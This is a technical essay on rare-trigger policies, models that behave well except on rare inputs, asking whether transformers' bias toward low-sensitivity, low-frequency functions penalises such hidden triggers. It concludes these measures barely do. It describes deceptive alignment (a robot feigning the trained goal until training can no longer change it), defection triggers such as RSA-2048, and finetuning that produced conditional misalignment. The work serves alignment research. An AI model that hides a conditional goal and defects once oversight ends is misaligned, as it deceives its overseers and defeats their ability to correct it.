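# Rare-trigger policies under sensitivity, frequency and description-length measures of simplicity

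## Policies that misbehave only on rare inputs, and four ways to measure their complexity

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input a system might receive. A chatbot's inputs are conversations and its outputs are replies. A rare-trigger policy, written f, matches a well-behaved policy, called the clean policy and written f₀, on almost every input. It defects on the few remaining inputs, called the trigger set, which means it does something there that its designers would object to.

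Interest in such policies comes largely from the worry that a system might acquire a hidden conditional goal, one that its designers did not intend and that it acts on only under certain conditions. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described how such a goal could survive training, and named the result deceptive alignment. Their toy case is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it heads for B at once, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that knows this and plans across runs therefore does better by its own objective if it goes to A until training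 can no longer change it.

From the outside, such a system is a rare-trigger policy whose trigger is any sign that training has ended. One possible sign listed by Hubinger and colleagues is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when they wrote, so no training environment could have contained the answer. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, calls such inputs defection triggers. It treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, which is a change to a model that alters its behaviour only when a secret trigger appears. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), gives a formal definition that does not refer to goals. The inputs are strings of n bits, and the original and altered functions disagree with probability at most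 ε.

Conditional misbehaviour can also arise without a scheming system or an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

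### Why training leaves rare inputs nearly untouched

The running example from here on is artificial and small enough to work out by hand. Inputs are strings of 100 bits. The clean policy always outputs "comply". The rare-trigger policy outputs "defect" when 20 designated bits match a fixed pattern, and "comply" otherwise; the other 80 bits make no difference. If every bit is a fair coin flip, the trigger probability α is 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The trigger set contains 2⁸⁰ strings (about a million billion billion), but this is a small share of all 2¹⁰⁰.

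Suppose training draws inputs by coin flips and deducts one point for each "defect". On any batch without a trigger input, f and f₀ get the same score, so the batch doesn't favor either policy. A run of 10,000 training inputs has about a 1% chance of including a trigger. With a million inputs the chance rises to about 61%, but the expected penalty for the rare-trigger policy is still only a millionth of a point per input. ARC observes, conversely, that if the two policies disagreed often, training would find and remove the disagreements.

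Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, met the same difficulty in small but real language models. They chose output tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models produced on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs, and needed about 4.3 billion samples per model and input type to establish the true rates. With 65,536 samples, plain sampling would almost always have estimated a rate of zero. The trigger rate in the running example is within their range, and a sample of that size would contain a trigger input about 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning chatbots on people's ratings, has the same problem. Hilton (2024), in a talk also titled *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, described it as good at improving average behaviour but said it gives no good guarantees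 about the worst case.

A network's behaviour on trigger inputs is still not arbitrary. Training on ordinary inputs changes the same weights that the network uses on trigger inputs, so its behaviour there depends on how it generalises. Hubinger and colleagues expect little pressure on a hidden objective once it stops affecting what a system does in training, but they make exceptions for random drift and any implicit penalties on running time or description length. If ordinary training does work against rare triggers, a built-in bias towards simple functions is an obvious possible reason, though how much it helps depends on what "simple" means.

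### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs, and worst-case sensitivity is its largest value. On n-bit inputs, both lie between 0 and n. The influence of a bit is the chance that flipping it changes the output on a random input. Average sensitivity is the sum of the influences of all the bits, so it is also called total influence.

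These definitions appear in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which studies the type of network behind current language models. Its experiments report average sensitivity divided by n, so a value of 0.1 on 20-bit inputs means that, on average, two of the 20 possible single-bit flips change the output.

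FIRST and PARITY, as Hahn and Rofin (2024) call them in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, are useful reference points. FIRST copies the first bit and ignores the rest. Only flipping the first bit changes the output, so the sensitivity is 1 at every input, and the average and worst case are both 1. PARITY computes whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Flipping any bit changes the output, so the average and worst case are both n, the highest possible.

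MAJORITY, which outputs whichever bit value is more common, has an average sensitivity well below its worst case. With 100 bits and ties counted as 0, a given bit matters only when exactly 50 of the other 99 bits are 1s, which happens with probability 0.0796. Summing over all 100 bits gives an average sensitivity of about 8. For large n the average grows like √(2n/π), as *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) shows for odd n.

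Very few inputs have a sensitivity anywhere near 8, though. At 51 ones and 49 zeros, flipping any of the 51 ones produces a tie and changes the result, so the sensitivity there is 51, which is the worst case. At an exact tie it is 50. Everywhere else it is zero, since one flip cannot overturn a lead of 60 to 40. About 16% of inputs therefore account for the whole average. (Hahn and Rofin put the sensitivity near a tie at n, which is about twice the true figure: flipping a bit on the losing side only widens the gap.)

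The clean policy in the running example has sensitivity zero at every input, because its output never changes. Any sensitivity in the rare-trigger policy must come from its trigger.

### Fourier weight and degree

A sound can be high or low in frequency, and so can a function on bits, once "frequency" has a suitable meaning. A sound wave is a sum of sine waves. A function on bits is a sum of parities. Write each bit as +1 or −1. The parity of a subset of bits is then simply their product, and every function on n bits has exactly one expansion as a sum of such products with numerical coefficients. This is its Fourier expansion. O'Donnell's first example is majority on three bits:

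MAJ₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

At the input (+1, +1, −1), the terms sum to ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = +1, the majority value. The coefficient of any subset is the average, over all inputs, of the function multiplied by that subset's parity. A coefficient of large magnitude means that the function and the parity usually agree, or usually disagree if the coefficient is negative.

The degree of a function is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero coefficient, so MAJ₃ has degree 3. The Fourier weight at degree d is the sum of the squared coefficients on subsets of size d. For a function with outputs ±1 the weights at all degrees add up to 1, which means that they can be read as shares. MAJ₃ has three quarters of its weight at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 3. (O'Donnell's lecture notes print one half for each, a slip, since the three squared coefficients at degree 1 are a quarter apiece.)

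High degree corresponds to high frequency because a parity over many bits changes sign whenever any one of them flips, so it alternates quickly as one moves between neighbouring inputs. For the same reason, average sensitivity equals the sum of each degree multiplied by the Fourier weight at that degree. For MAJ₃ this gives 1 × ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5. Counting directly gives the same value, since the two unanimous inputs have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2, for a mean of 12/8.

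A function's degree is set by its highest-degree nonzero coefficient, however small, so a function can have high degree even when most of its weight is at low degrees. MAJORITY and PARITY on 100 bits both have degree 100, but about 63% of MAJORITY's weight is at degree 1 and only about 0.6% is at degree 100. The three landmark functions compare as follows on 100-bit inputs.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Worst-case sensitivity | Degree | Weight at degree 1 |
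|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| MAJORITY | about 8 | 51 | 100 | about 63% |
| PARITY | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

If we write "comply" as +1 and "defect" as −1, the clean policy is the constant function +1. It has degree 0, and all of its weight is on the empty subset.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a function in a fixed code or programming language. A policy on 100-bit inputs can be specified by listing its output for every input, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits. Most functions have no description much shorter than that, because there are far more functions than short descriptions. The functions people give names to are exceptions. PARITY, for example, has the highest possible sensitivity but one of the shortest descriptions, a single line of code that multiplies all the bits together. The choice of programming language has a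 limited effect, because a translator between two general-purpose languages has a fixed length, and switching adds at most that many bits to any description.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program for it, which no algorithm can compute in general. Average sensitivity is easier to estimate, by repeatedly flipping a random bit of a random input and checking whether the output changes. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention this contrast when they explain their choice of measure, but researchers still dispute which measure suits neural networks best. For instance, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) prefer robustness to noise on all inputs at once in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*.

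Description length can also measure a goal instead of a whole policy. Hubinger and colleagues use a goal's length in bits to model how easily training reaches it. The two measurements can differ greatly, since a goal that fits in a sentence may produce behaviour that would take far more text to describe case by case.

### Rare under which distribution?

The one-in-a-million figure for the running example assumed that every bit is a fair coin flip. That assumption is a reference distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. Trigger probability, average sensitivity and Fourier weight depend on the reference distribution, while worst-case sensitivity, degree and description length do not. The form of Fourier weight given above assumes uniform bits. Definitions often leave the distribution unstated, though *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026), a paper on constraint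 satisfaction problems, includes it in the symbol for influence.

The choice of input distribution can greatly change the result. If each bit is a 1 with probability 0.9, nearly every 100-bit input has a large surplus of 1s, and the average sensitivity of MAJORITY falls from 8 to almost zero. On a distribution made up only of near-ties, it is about 50. In the running example, if the trigger pattern is twenty 1s, the same policy's α rises from one in a million to about 12% under the 90% distribution.

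For a real system, we need to distinguish at least three input distributions: the one in training, the one in deployment, and the uniform distribution that most of the mathematics assumes. Suppose that every training input begins with a 0, and that a policy defects whenever the first bit is a 1. The trigger never occurs in training but covers half of all bit strings, and under the uniform distribution the policy is just FIRST with its outputs relabelled. Deployment can differ from training in the same way. If the first bit records whether the current date is after the end of training, every input in deployment is a trigger.

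Wu and Hilton give two reasons to care about behaviour too rare to show up in training. First, a deployed system may handle far more inputs than it saw in training. At ten million uniformly random inputs a day, the policy in the running example would defect nine or ten times daily. Second, the input distribution can shift, sometimes because of an adversary, since anyone who knows the 20-bit pattern can enter it every time. Dubiński and colleagues measured the effect of one such shift after finetuning GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and insecure code, with code making up 20% of the data. The model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% with an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string. How often the model is misaligned in deployment therefore depends on who is using it.

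Belrose and Pope (2024) make the case for treating simplicity as reassuring in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were replying to *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which argued that a very wide range of hidden goals is compatible with high reward in training. One of their objections is that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, "functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change", while a scheming system has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. They don't specify whether the change must be small on average or at every input, or over which distribution. Trained networks do tend towards functions with low sensitivity and low frequency. Does that tendency count against a policy that complies on all but one input in a million?

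## Why a rare trigger barely changes average sensitivity or high-frequency weight

A preference for low average sensitivity, or for little Fourier weight at high degrees, barely penalizes a policy that complies on all but one input in a million. With uniformly random inputs, both measures are averages over the whole input space, so changing the policy's output on so few inputs changes them very little. The bounds below hold for any clean policy and any trigger set.

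### Counting edges of the cube

The 2ⁿ possible inputs form the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in a single bit. Every corner has n edges. An edge is a boundary edge if the policy's outputs at its two ends differ. The sensitivity at an input is the number of boundary edges that meet there. Summing the sensitivities of all inputs counts every boundary edge twice, so the average sensitivity is twice the number of boundary edges divided by 2ⁿ.

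Now reverse the clean policy's output on a trigger set of α2ⁿ inputs. This can create or remove a boundary edge only where at least one end of the edge lies in the trigger set. Each trigger input has n edges, so the reversal affects at most nα2ⁿ of them, and

|average sensitivity of f − average sensitivity of f₀| ≤ 2nα

In the running example, 2nα is 200/1,048,576, or about 0.00019. A trigger can also lower average sensitivity. If the clean policy is PARITY, every edge is a boundary edge, and reversing the output at a single input removes all n boundary edges at that input.

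The exact figure for the running example is smaller still. A trigger input has sensitivity 20, because breaking any of the 20 pattern bits restores "comply" and the other 80 bits make no difference. An input that misses the pattern by one bit has sensitivity 1, and there are 20 such near misses for every trigger input. Everywhere else the sensitivity is zero. The average is therefore (20 + 20) × 2⁻²⁰, or 3.8×10⁻⁵. For a pattern of k bits it is

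2k · 2⁻ᵏ

The bound of 2nα is five times the actual increase here, because 80 of the 100 edges at each trigger input lead to another trigger input. Any clean policy that ignores the k pattern bits, constant or not, gains exactly 2k · 2⁻ᵏ in average sensitivity if the trigger reverses the policy's output. Edges within the trigger set keep their status because both ends reverse, and only edges along the pattern bits become boundary edges.

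The average sensitivity of FIRST, which copies one bit, is about 26,000 times that of the rare-trigger policy. For 100-bit MAJORITY, the ratio is about 200,000. Even very smooth functions, such as MEAN, which outputs the average of all the bits, have a higher average sensitivity than the policy. For real-valued functions, Hahn and Rofin add up a quarter of the squared change in output from flipping each bit. This gives MEAN an average sensitivity of 1/n, or 0.01 on 100 bits, which is about 260 times the policy's.

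Such a small number is also hard to measure, because random bit flips would change the rare-trigger policy's output only about once in 2.6 million trials.

### Rarer triggers score as simpler

Each extra bit in the trigger pattern halves the trigger probability but adds only one more bit whose flip changes the output on a trigger input. Average sensitivity is 1 for one-bit and two-bit patterns and falls as the pattern gets longer.

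| Pattern bits (k) | Trigger probability (α) | Average sensitivity | Fourier weight outside the constant term | Mean degree of that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.020 | 0.0039 | 5.0 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 3.8×10⁻⁵ | 3.8×10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| 40 | about 1 in a trillion | 7.3×10⁻¹¹ | 3.6×10⁻¹² | 20 |

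Measured by average sensitivity, a policy that waits for a 40-bit password is therefore far simpler than one that waits for a 10-bit password, and both are simpler than a policy that copies one input bit.

A more complicated trigger condition might raise average sensitivity more than a fixed pattern does, but only slightly. If the clean policy is constant, any trigger set of probability α ≤ 1/2 gives an average sensitivity of at least 2α log₂(1/α). A fixed k-bit pattern attains this bound exactly, because log₂(1/α) is then k. The bound is the edge-isoperimetric inequality, which O'Donnell says Harper first proved in 1964. Keller and Lifshitz (2017), in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*, give it as the basic lower bound for functions that rarely take one of their values.

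The average sensitivity of every trigger set of probability 2⁻²⁰ on 100 bits is therefore between 0.000038 and 0.00019. Sets of randomly chosen strings are near the top of that range because they contain almost no neighbouring pairs, and they have no short description. Average sensitivity depends on how rare the trigger is and hardly on how complicated it is.

Suppose a learner's preference for a function falls by a fixed factor for each unit of average sensitivity. That factor would have to be about 2²⁶²¹⁴ for the learner to favour the clean policy over the rare-trigger policy by two to one. The learner would then also favour a constant function over FIRST by about 2²⁶²¹⁴ to one, yet Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn FIRST and similar functions well. A graded preference of any plausible strength therefore gives almost no reason to pick the clean policy. A learner that always chose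 the least sensitive function compatible with its data would still pick it, however small the difference in sensitivity.

### The bound on Fourier weight

The argument for Fourier weight uses Parseval's theorem, by which the average of a function's squared value equals the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients. With outputs of +1 and −1, the difference g = f − f₀ is +2 or −2 on the trigger set and 0 everywhere else. Its average squared value is therefore 4α, and so is the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients.

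Now pick a degree d and list the coefficients of f₀ on all subsets larger than d. Treat the list as a vector. Its length is the square root of the clean policy's weight above degree d. To get the same list for f, add the corresponding coefficients of g, which form a vector of length at most 2√α. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

√(weight of f above d) ≤ √(weight of f₀ above d) + 2√α

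In the running example, 2√α is 1/512, or about 0.002. The clean policy has no weight above degree 0, so the rare-trigger policy's weight above any degree is at most 4α, or about 3.8×10⁻⁶.

If the clean policy f₀ already has some high-degree weight, the square roots allow a larger increase. For example, if f₀ has 1% of its weight above degree d, f may have up to 1.04%. This increase of 0.04 percentage points is still small, though it is about a hundred times 4α, and it requires the trigger's coefficients to line up with the clean policy's high-degree coefficients.

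### Where the trigger's weight sits

The spectrum of a pattern trigger has an exact formula. For each pattern bit xᵢ, with required value aᵢ, the expression (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 if the bit matches and 0 if it doesn't. The product of these k expressions equals 1 on the trigger set and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it out gives one term for every subset of the pattern bits, each with a coefficient of plus or minus 2⁻ᵏ. The policy itself is 1 minus twice this product. For k = 2, with a pattern of two −1s, it is

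½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

which O'Donnell uses as an opening example under the name max₂. It equals −1 only when both bits are −1.

In general, every nonempty subset of the pattern bits has a coefficient of magnitude 2 · 2⁻ᵏ, and its square is 4α². All these subsets carry equal weight, so the weight at a given degree depends only on how many subsets have that size:

weight at degree d = 4α × C(k, d) / 2ᵏ, for d ≥ 1

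where C(k, d) is the number of ways to choose d bits out of k. The fraction C(k, d)/2ᵏ is the probability of getting d heads in k fair coin flips, a binomial distribution centred on k/2. The total over all d ≥ 1 is 4α(1 − α), so for small α it is almost exactly 4α. As a check, multiplying each weight by its degree and adding up gives 4α × k/2, which is 2k · 2⁻ᵏ again.

For k = 20, about 74% of the policy's non-constant weight lies at degrees 8 to 12, and only 2% at degrees 1 to 5. Whether the policy counts as "high-frequency" depends on the denominator. Weight above degree 5 is 98% of the non-constant weight but only 0.0004% of the total weight, compared with about 20% of the total for 100-bit MAJORITY. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, makes the same point about the AND of n bits, which is an n-bit pattern trigger. It has the highest possible degree, n, but under uniform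 inputs it is "basically the constant all-false function".

Dividing average sensitivity by the variance of a policy's output corrects for the trigger's rarity and reverses the ranking. The variance equals the policy's non-constant weight, so this ratio is the mean degree in the last column of the table above. O'Donnell uses it in his account of a theorem by Kahn, Kalai and Linial. The ratio is 1 for FIRST, about 8 for MAJORITY, 10 for the running example and 100 for PARITY, and for a trigger policy it grows with every pattern bit. But the reversal depends on the clean policy being constant. If a clean policy complies with half of all requests and refuses the other half, its variance is already 1, and adding a rare trigger barely changes the ratio.

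The high-degree terms affect what the policy outputs on trigger inputs. Bun describes an algorithm by Linial, Mansour and Nisan that estimates a function's coefficients up to some degree from random samples, adds up those terms and outputs the sign of the sum. Suppose the algorithm had exact coefficients for the running example. With a cutoff at degree 5, the sum on trigger inputs is 0.96, so the output is "comply". Any cutoff up to degree 9 gives the clean policy, and any cutoff from degree 10 upward reproduces the defection exactly. A hard limit of degree 9 or lower would therefore remove the trigger, even though a penalty on weight would barely affect it.

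This applies to truncated Fourier expansions, but not to every model built from simple parts. For example, a model can compute the policy by counting how many pattern bits match and applying a threshold, and the count has degree 1. The policy's Fourier spectrum also doesn't determine how quickly gradient training would learn the high-degree terms.

### Any rare trigger has mostly high-degree weight

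A fixed pattern is only one kind of trigger, and some other set of equally rare inputs might conceivably have its weight at low degrees. The level-k inequality rules this out for uniform inputs. The k in its name is a degree, written d here because k already counts pattern bits. In O'Donnell's version, a function that equals 1 on a fraction α of inputs and 0 on the rest satisfies

weight at degrees 0 to d ≤ α² × ((2e/d) ln(1/α))ᵈ

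for every whole number d from 1 to 2 ln(1/α). The total weight of such a function is α, so the extra factor of α keeps the low-degree share small. At α = 2⁻²⁰, degrees up to 3 can hold at most 1.5% of the weight and degrees up to 4 at most 12%. (The pattern trigger has far less there: 0.13% and 0.59%.) By degree 5 the limit has risen to 74%, and it no longer excludes much.

The reason is that small sets of inputs are unstable under noise. If we start with a random trigger input and replace each bit, with probability 10%, by a fresh coin flip, O'Donnell's small-set expansion theorem implies that the result is still a trigger input with probability at most 48%, for any trigger set of probability 2⁻²⁰. For the 20-bit pattern, the probability is 36%. Low-degree functions change little under this noise, so a function that changes this much can't have most of its weight at low degrees.

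If the clean policy isn't constant, the relevant function is half the difference between the two policies, and its values are −1, 0 and 1. Proving the inequality for such functions is an exercise in Rothvoss's *Problem Set 9* (2025).

The requirement of fair coin flips matters. *Sharp Hypercontractivity for Global Functions* (2023) describes how the theory breaks down for biased bits and illustrates this with the function that copies a single bit. Suppose one bit is 1 only once in a million inputs, and the policy defects whenever that bit is 1. In the Fourier expansion adapted to this distribution, the non-constant weight is still about 4α, but all of it is now at degree 1.

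The edge-counting bound fails in this case. Flipping the rare bit changes the output on every input, so the average sensitivity is 1 even though α is one in a million. This can't happen under uniform inputs, because a small trigger set has too few edges to be one flip away from most other inputs, but under a skewed distribution very unlikely inputs can be one flip away from all the likely ones. A flag that records whether training has ended would be a trigger of this kind, and a tester who flipped random bits of ordinary inputs would hit it about once in a hundred tries. The tester would be unlikely to find a 20-bit pattern this way unless ordinary inputs often came within one bit of matching it.

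### Measured bounds for language models

Haris and colleagues estimated how much high-degree weight several real language models could have. For sequences of 256 tokens, they bounded the weight at degree 15 and above in two ways.

One measure of high-degree weight is average sensitivity, the sum of each degree multiplied by its weight. If a function's average sensitivity is low, it can't have much weight at high degrees. The other measure is noise stability, the average product of the function's outputs on two correlated copies of an input. If the correlation is ρ, noise stability is the sum of the weights at each degree d, each multiplied by ρᵈ, so a function that stays stable under noise must have most of its weight at low degrees.

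| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |

These numbers are low, which supports the general claim that language models lean towards low frequencies, but they are still large compared with the weight from a rare trigger. In the running example, the entire non-constant weight is 3.8×10⁻⁶, about 130 times smaller than the tightest bound for GPT-2 and about 4,000 times smaller than the tightest bound for Gemma. Only 2% of that weight is at degree 15 or above.

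With a constant clean policy, a trigger could occur in one input in 8,000 and still fit under GPT-2's bound, even if all its weight were at high degrees. For Gemma the corresponding rate is about one in 250. (This reads the values as fractions of the total weight. The table's label is "percentage of weight", and if they were literal percentages the GPT-2 bound would be 5×10⁻⁶, still above 4α for the running example.)

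The comparison is good only for orders of magnitude, because the input distributions differ. The figure of 4α for the running example assumes uniform bits. Haris and colleagues define noise stability for Gaussian inputs and replace parities with Hermite polynomials, which play the same role for real-valued inputs. They measured influence separately, using both uniform inputs and the distribution that the model learns.

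Like average sensitivity, noise stability barely changes when a rare trigger is added. Reversing the output on a trigger set can affect whether two noisy copies agree only if at least one of them is a trigger input, which happens with probability at most 2α. For policies with outputs of +1 and −1, noise stability is 1 minus twice the chance of disagreement, so it changes by at most 4α. This bound holds whenever each copy follows the reference distribution, so it also applies to Gaussian inputs.

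### Friedgut's junta theorem

A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its input bits. Friedgut (1998) proved the best-known link between juntas and sensitivity in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates*. The result is weaker evidence against hidden conditions than it first appears. It seems to leave little room for an obscure 20-bit password in a model with low average sensitivity, because it seems to imply that only a few of the model's inputs matter.

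The theorem shows that if a function's average sensitivity is at most M, then for any ε between 0 and 1, some junta that depends on at most 2^(C·M/ε) bits, where C is a fixed constant, agrees with the function on all but a fraction ε of inputs. This is weaker than the theorem's title, because the function itself may depend on many more bits. In a survey of the subject, Friedgut poses the underlying question in the same form, with a junta whose size may depend on the precision of the approximation.

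If a clean policy copies bit 100 and a trigger reverses its output when the first 20 bits match a pattern, the resulting policy has an average sensitivity of 1.000038. With ε set to 1%, the clean policy is a valid approximating junta, because it depends on one bit and differs from the triggered policy on only about one input in a million. The theorem therefore holds even though this junta omits the 20 bits that control the defection.

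O'Donnell's proof builds the junta from only the bits whose influence exceeds a threshold. Because nearly all of this policy's weight is at degree 1, the threshold can be about 1.1×10⁻⁵ at ε = 1%. Each pattern bit has an influence of 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1.9×10⁻⁶, which is below the threshold, so the pattern bits drop out.

Choosing ε smaller than α forces the junta to get some of the trigger inputs right, but it also makes the theorem's limit on the junta's size useless. For the policy that copies bit 100, M/ε is more than a million, so with C = 1 the limit is above 2^1,000,000 bits, while the input has only 100. With a constant clean policy, M is far smaller, but M/ε still exceeds 40, so the limit is above a trillion bits.

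This is an instance of a general weakness in Friedgut's theorem. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?*, note that the theorem gives strong information only while average sensitivity grows more slowly than the logarithm of n, and becomes useless once it grows faster. Reducing the allowed error ε has the same effect as raising the average sensitivity M, since only the ratio M/ε enters the exponent. *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (2022) strengthens the theorem, but its conclusion is still that a junta approximates the function.

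Haris and colleagues instead criticise the theorem as too loose to explain how few tokens matter in practice. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, they found that only 5 to 10 of 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, whereas they take the theorem to allow up to 1,024. At most 10 tokens could have met that threshold, because the influences add up to the total. The result still shows that influence is concentrated, since those 5 to 10 tokens must carry at least half of it.

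Every other token also had some influence, and a rare trigger adds very little. With uniform bits, adding a trigger of probability α changes the influence of any single bit by at most 2α, which is two parts in a million in the running example, so a plot of influence by position would look the same with or without the trigger.

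## What the low-sensitivity results on transformers prove and what they leave open

Real networks could still disfavour rare triggers more strongly than this arithmetic suggests. The experiments and theorems on transformers involve particular inputs, weights and training procedures, and any of these might disfavour a trigger in a way that average sensitivity does not. In most of the results, though, the rare-trigger policy does as well as the clean policy, or so nearly as well that the difference hardly matters. The few results that disfavour it either exclude harmless functions too or depend on special conditions, such as noisy training inputs.

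### Random networks and random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues provided the early evidence in 2022 by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time. They gave untrained networks random weights and estimated the average sensitivity of the function each one computed. With weights drawn evenly from −10 to 10, transformers clustered at very low sensitivity and LSTMs did not. With the usual starting weights, both types had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower.

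Another experiment tested how often random networks compute PARITY, which is one of about 4.3 billion functions on five-bit strings. About one in 30,000 LSTMs computed it, but none of 10 million transformers did. This is good evidence that transformers tend not to compute the most sensitive functions. By contrast, the rare-trigger policy's average sensitivity, divided by the number of bits as in these experiments, is 0.0000004. A random transformer that computed it would therefore have counted as another example of low sensitivity.

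Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random binary labels. Average sensitivity rose during training. By the time the networks fitted every label, the transformers had learned much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs had.

However, the transformers learned functions more sensitive than the training data required. A function can fit such data by giving the same answer everywhere except on stored exceptions, of which there are at most 500. Each exception adds at most 80 to the total sensitivity over all 2⁴⁰ strings (40 at the exception itself and 1 at each of its 40 neighbours), so the average is at most about 3.6×10⁻⁸. An estimate from 10,000 strings, the sample size used for random networks, would almost certainly have been zero. Since sensitivity rose measurably, the transformers must have extended both labels to many strings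 outside the training set.

These transformers therefore would not always pick the clean policy over the rare-trigger policy. A learner that did would have fitted the random labels with a list of up to 500 rare exceptions, each with a trigger that occurs on one string in a trillion.

Transformers' bias toward low sensitivity also doesn't stop them from learning conditional rules that the data support. When trained on 50-bit strings with a tenth of the labels wrong, they learned every function of three designated bits. One of these functions outputs 1 only when the three bits match a fixed pattern, so it is a pattern trigger with α = 1/8.

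### A choice between two rules that fit the data

When the training data contains no triggers, the clean policy and the rare-trigger policy fit it equally well. The most relevant experiments are therefore those in which a network could learn either of two equally successful rules. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave a small attention model such a choice. The label of each training sequence could be predicted either from a token that appeared only with that label or from the majority among a larger set of common tokens.

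In two versions of the data, the model learned whichever rule had the lower sensitivity. In the first, the rule that relied on the telltale token had a sensitivity of 0 and the rule that relied on the majority had 0.29. In the second, the telltale-token rule had 0.034 and the majority rule had 0. To test which rule the model had learned, the telltale token was swapped for the opposite label's. Accuracy fell to zero in the first version and stayed high in the second.

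The model learned the less sensitive rule both times, once when the sensitivity gap between the rules was only 0.034. The gap between the clean and rare-trigger policies is about 90,000 times smaller, and the experiment gives no reason to think a gap that small would have any effect.

The same researchers measured sensitivity in larger image and text models. They added random noise to one token at a time (an image patch, or the vector representing a piece of a word) and recorded how often the prediction changed.

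| Task | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.083 to 0.37 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.010 | 0.045 to 0.056 |
| MRPC (pairs of sentences) | 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.15 |
| QQP (pairs of questions) | 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.09 |

Transformers had the lowest sensitivity on every task, but the evidence for text is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs on two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB.

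Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity on training inputs, which matters for a hidden trigger. If every training input lacks at least two of the trigger's tokens in the right places, noise on a single token can't complete the trigger, so the clean policy and the rare-trigger policy get exactly the same score. Under uniformly random bits, by contrast, their scores differed slightly.

The reported benefits of low sensitivity were also measured on ordinary inputs. On photographs with 14 kinds of corruption, including blur and simulated bad weather, transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks in almost every case. Training a transformer to be less sensitive improved its accuracy further. It also led to a flatter minimum, which means that small random changes to the weights had less effect on the outputs. These weight changes shifted the output by an average of 9.0, down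 from 39.2, and changed 40% of predictions, down from 53%. A policy that defects only on a trigger could get the same results as one that never defects, since none of these tests includes the trigger.

Their theorem linking sensitivity to robustness is different, because it uses worst-case sensitivity, which a rare trigger does raise. If s is the worst-case sensitivity, and a noisy copy of an input has correlation ρ with the original, the output differs between the two with probability at most

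½ (1 − ρ^(s²))

In the running example, s is 20. At ρ = 0.9, where noise replaces each bit with a fresh coin flip 10% of the time, the bound on the probability that the output changes is almost exactly ½. The true probability is 1.2×10⁻⁶. The rare-trigger policy is therefore very robust on average, but the theorem's bound is too weak to show it. Conversely, low average sensitivity measured on training inputs doesn't establish the low worst-case sensitivity that the theorem requires.

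### Noise in the training inputs

Noise has a different effect if it is present during training. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) labelled random bit strings with a target function, then flipped each bit with probability p without changing the labels. They trained networks on the noisy strings and tested them on clean ones.

Transformers did well when the target was the parity of a few bits or the majority of an odd number of bits. For majorities of three or five bits, with 2,000 training strings and modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But transformers typically failed on random functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

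To explain this, Peters and colleagues compare the target with the best possible guess from a noisy string. For parities and odd majorities, the best guess is the target function itself. For random functions, it is often a different function but rarely a more sensitive one, and transformers tend to learn a simpler function than the target.

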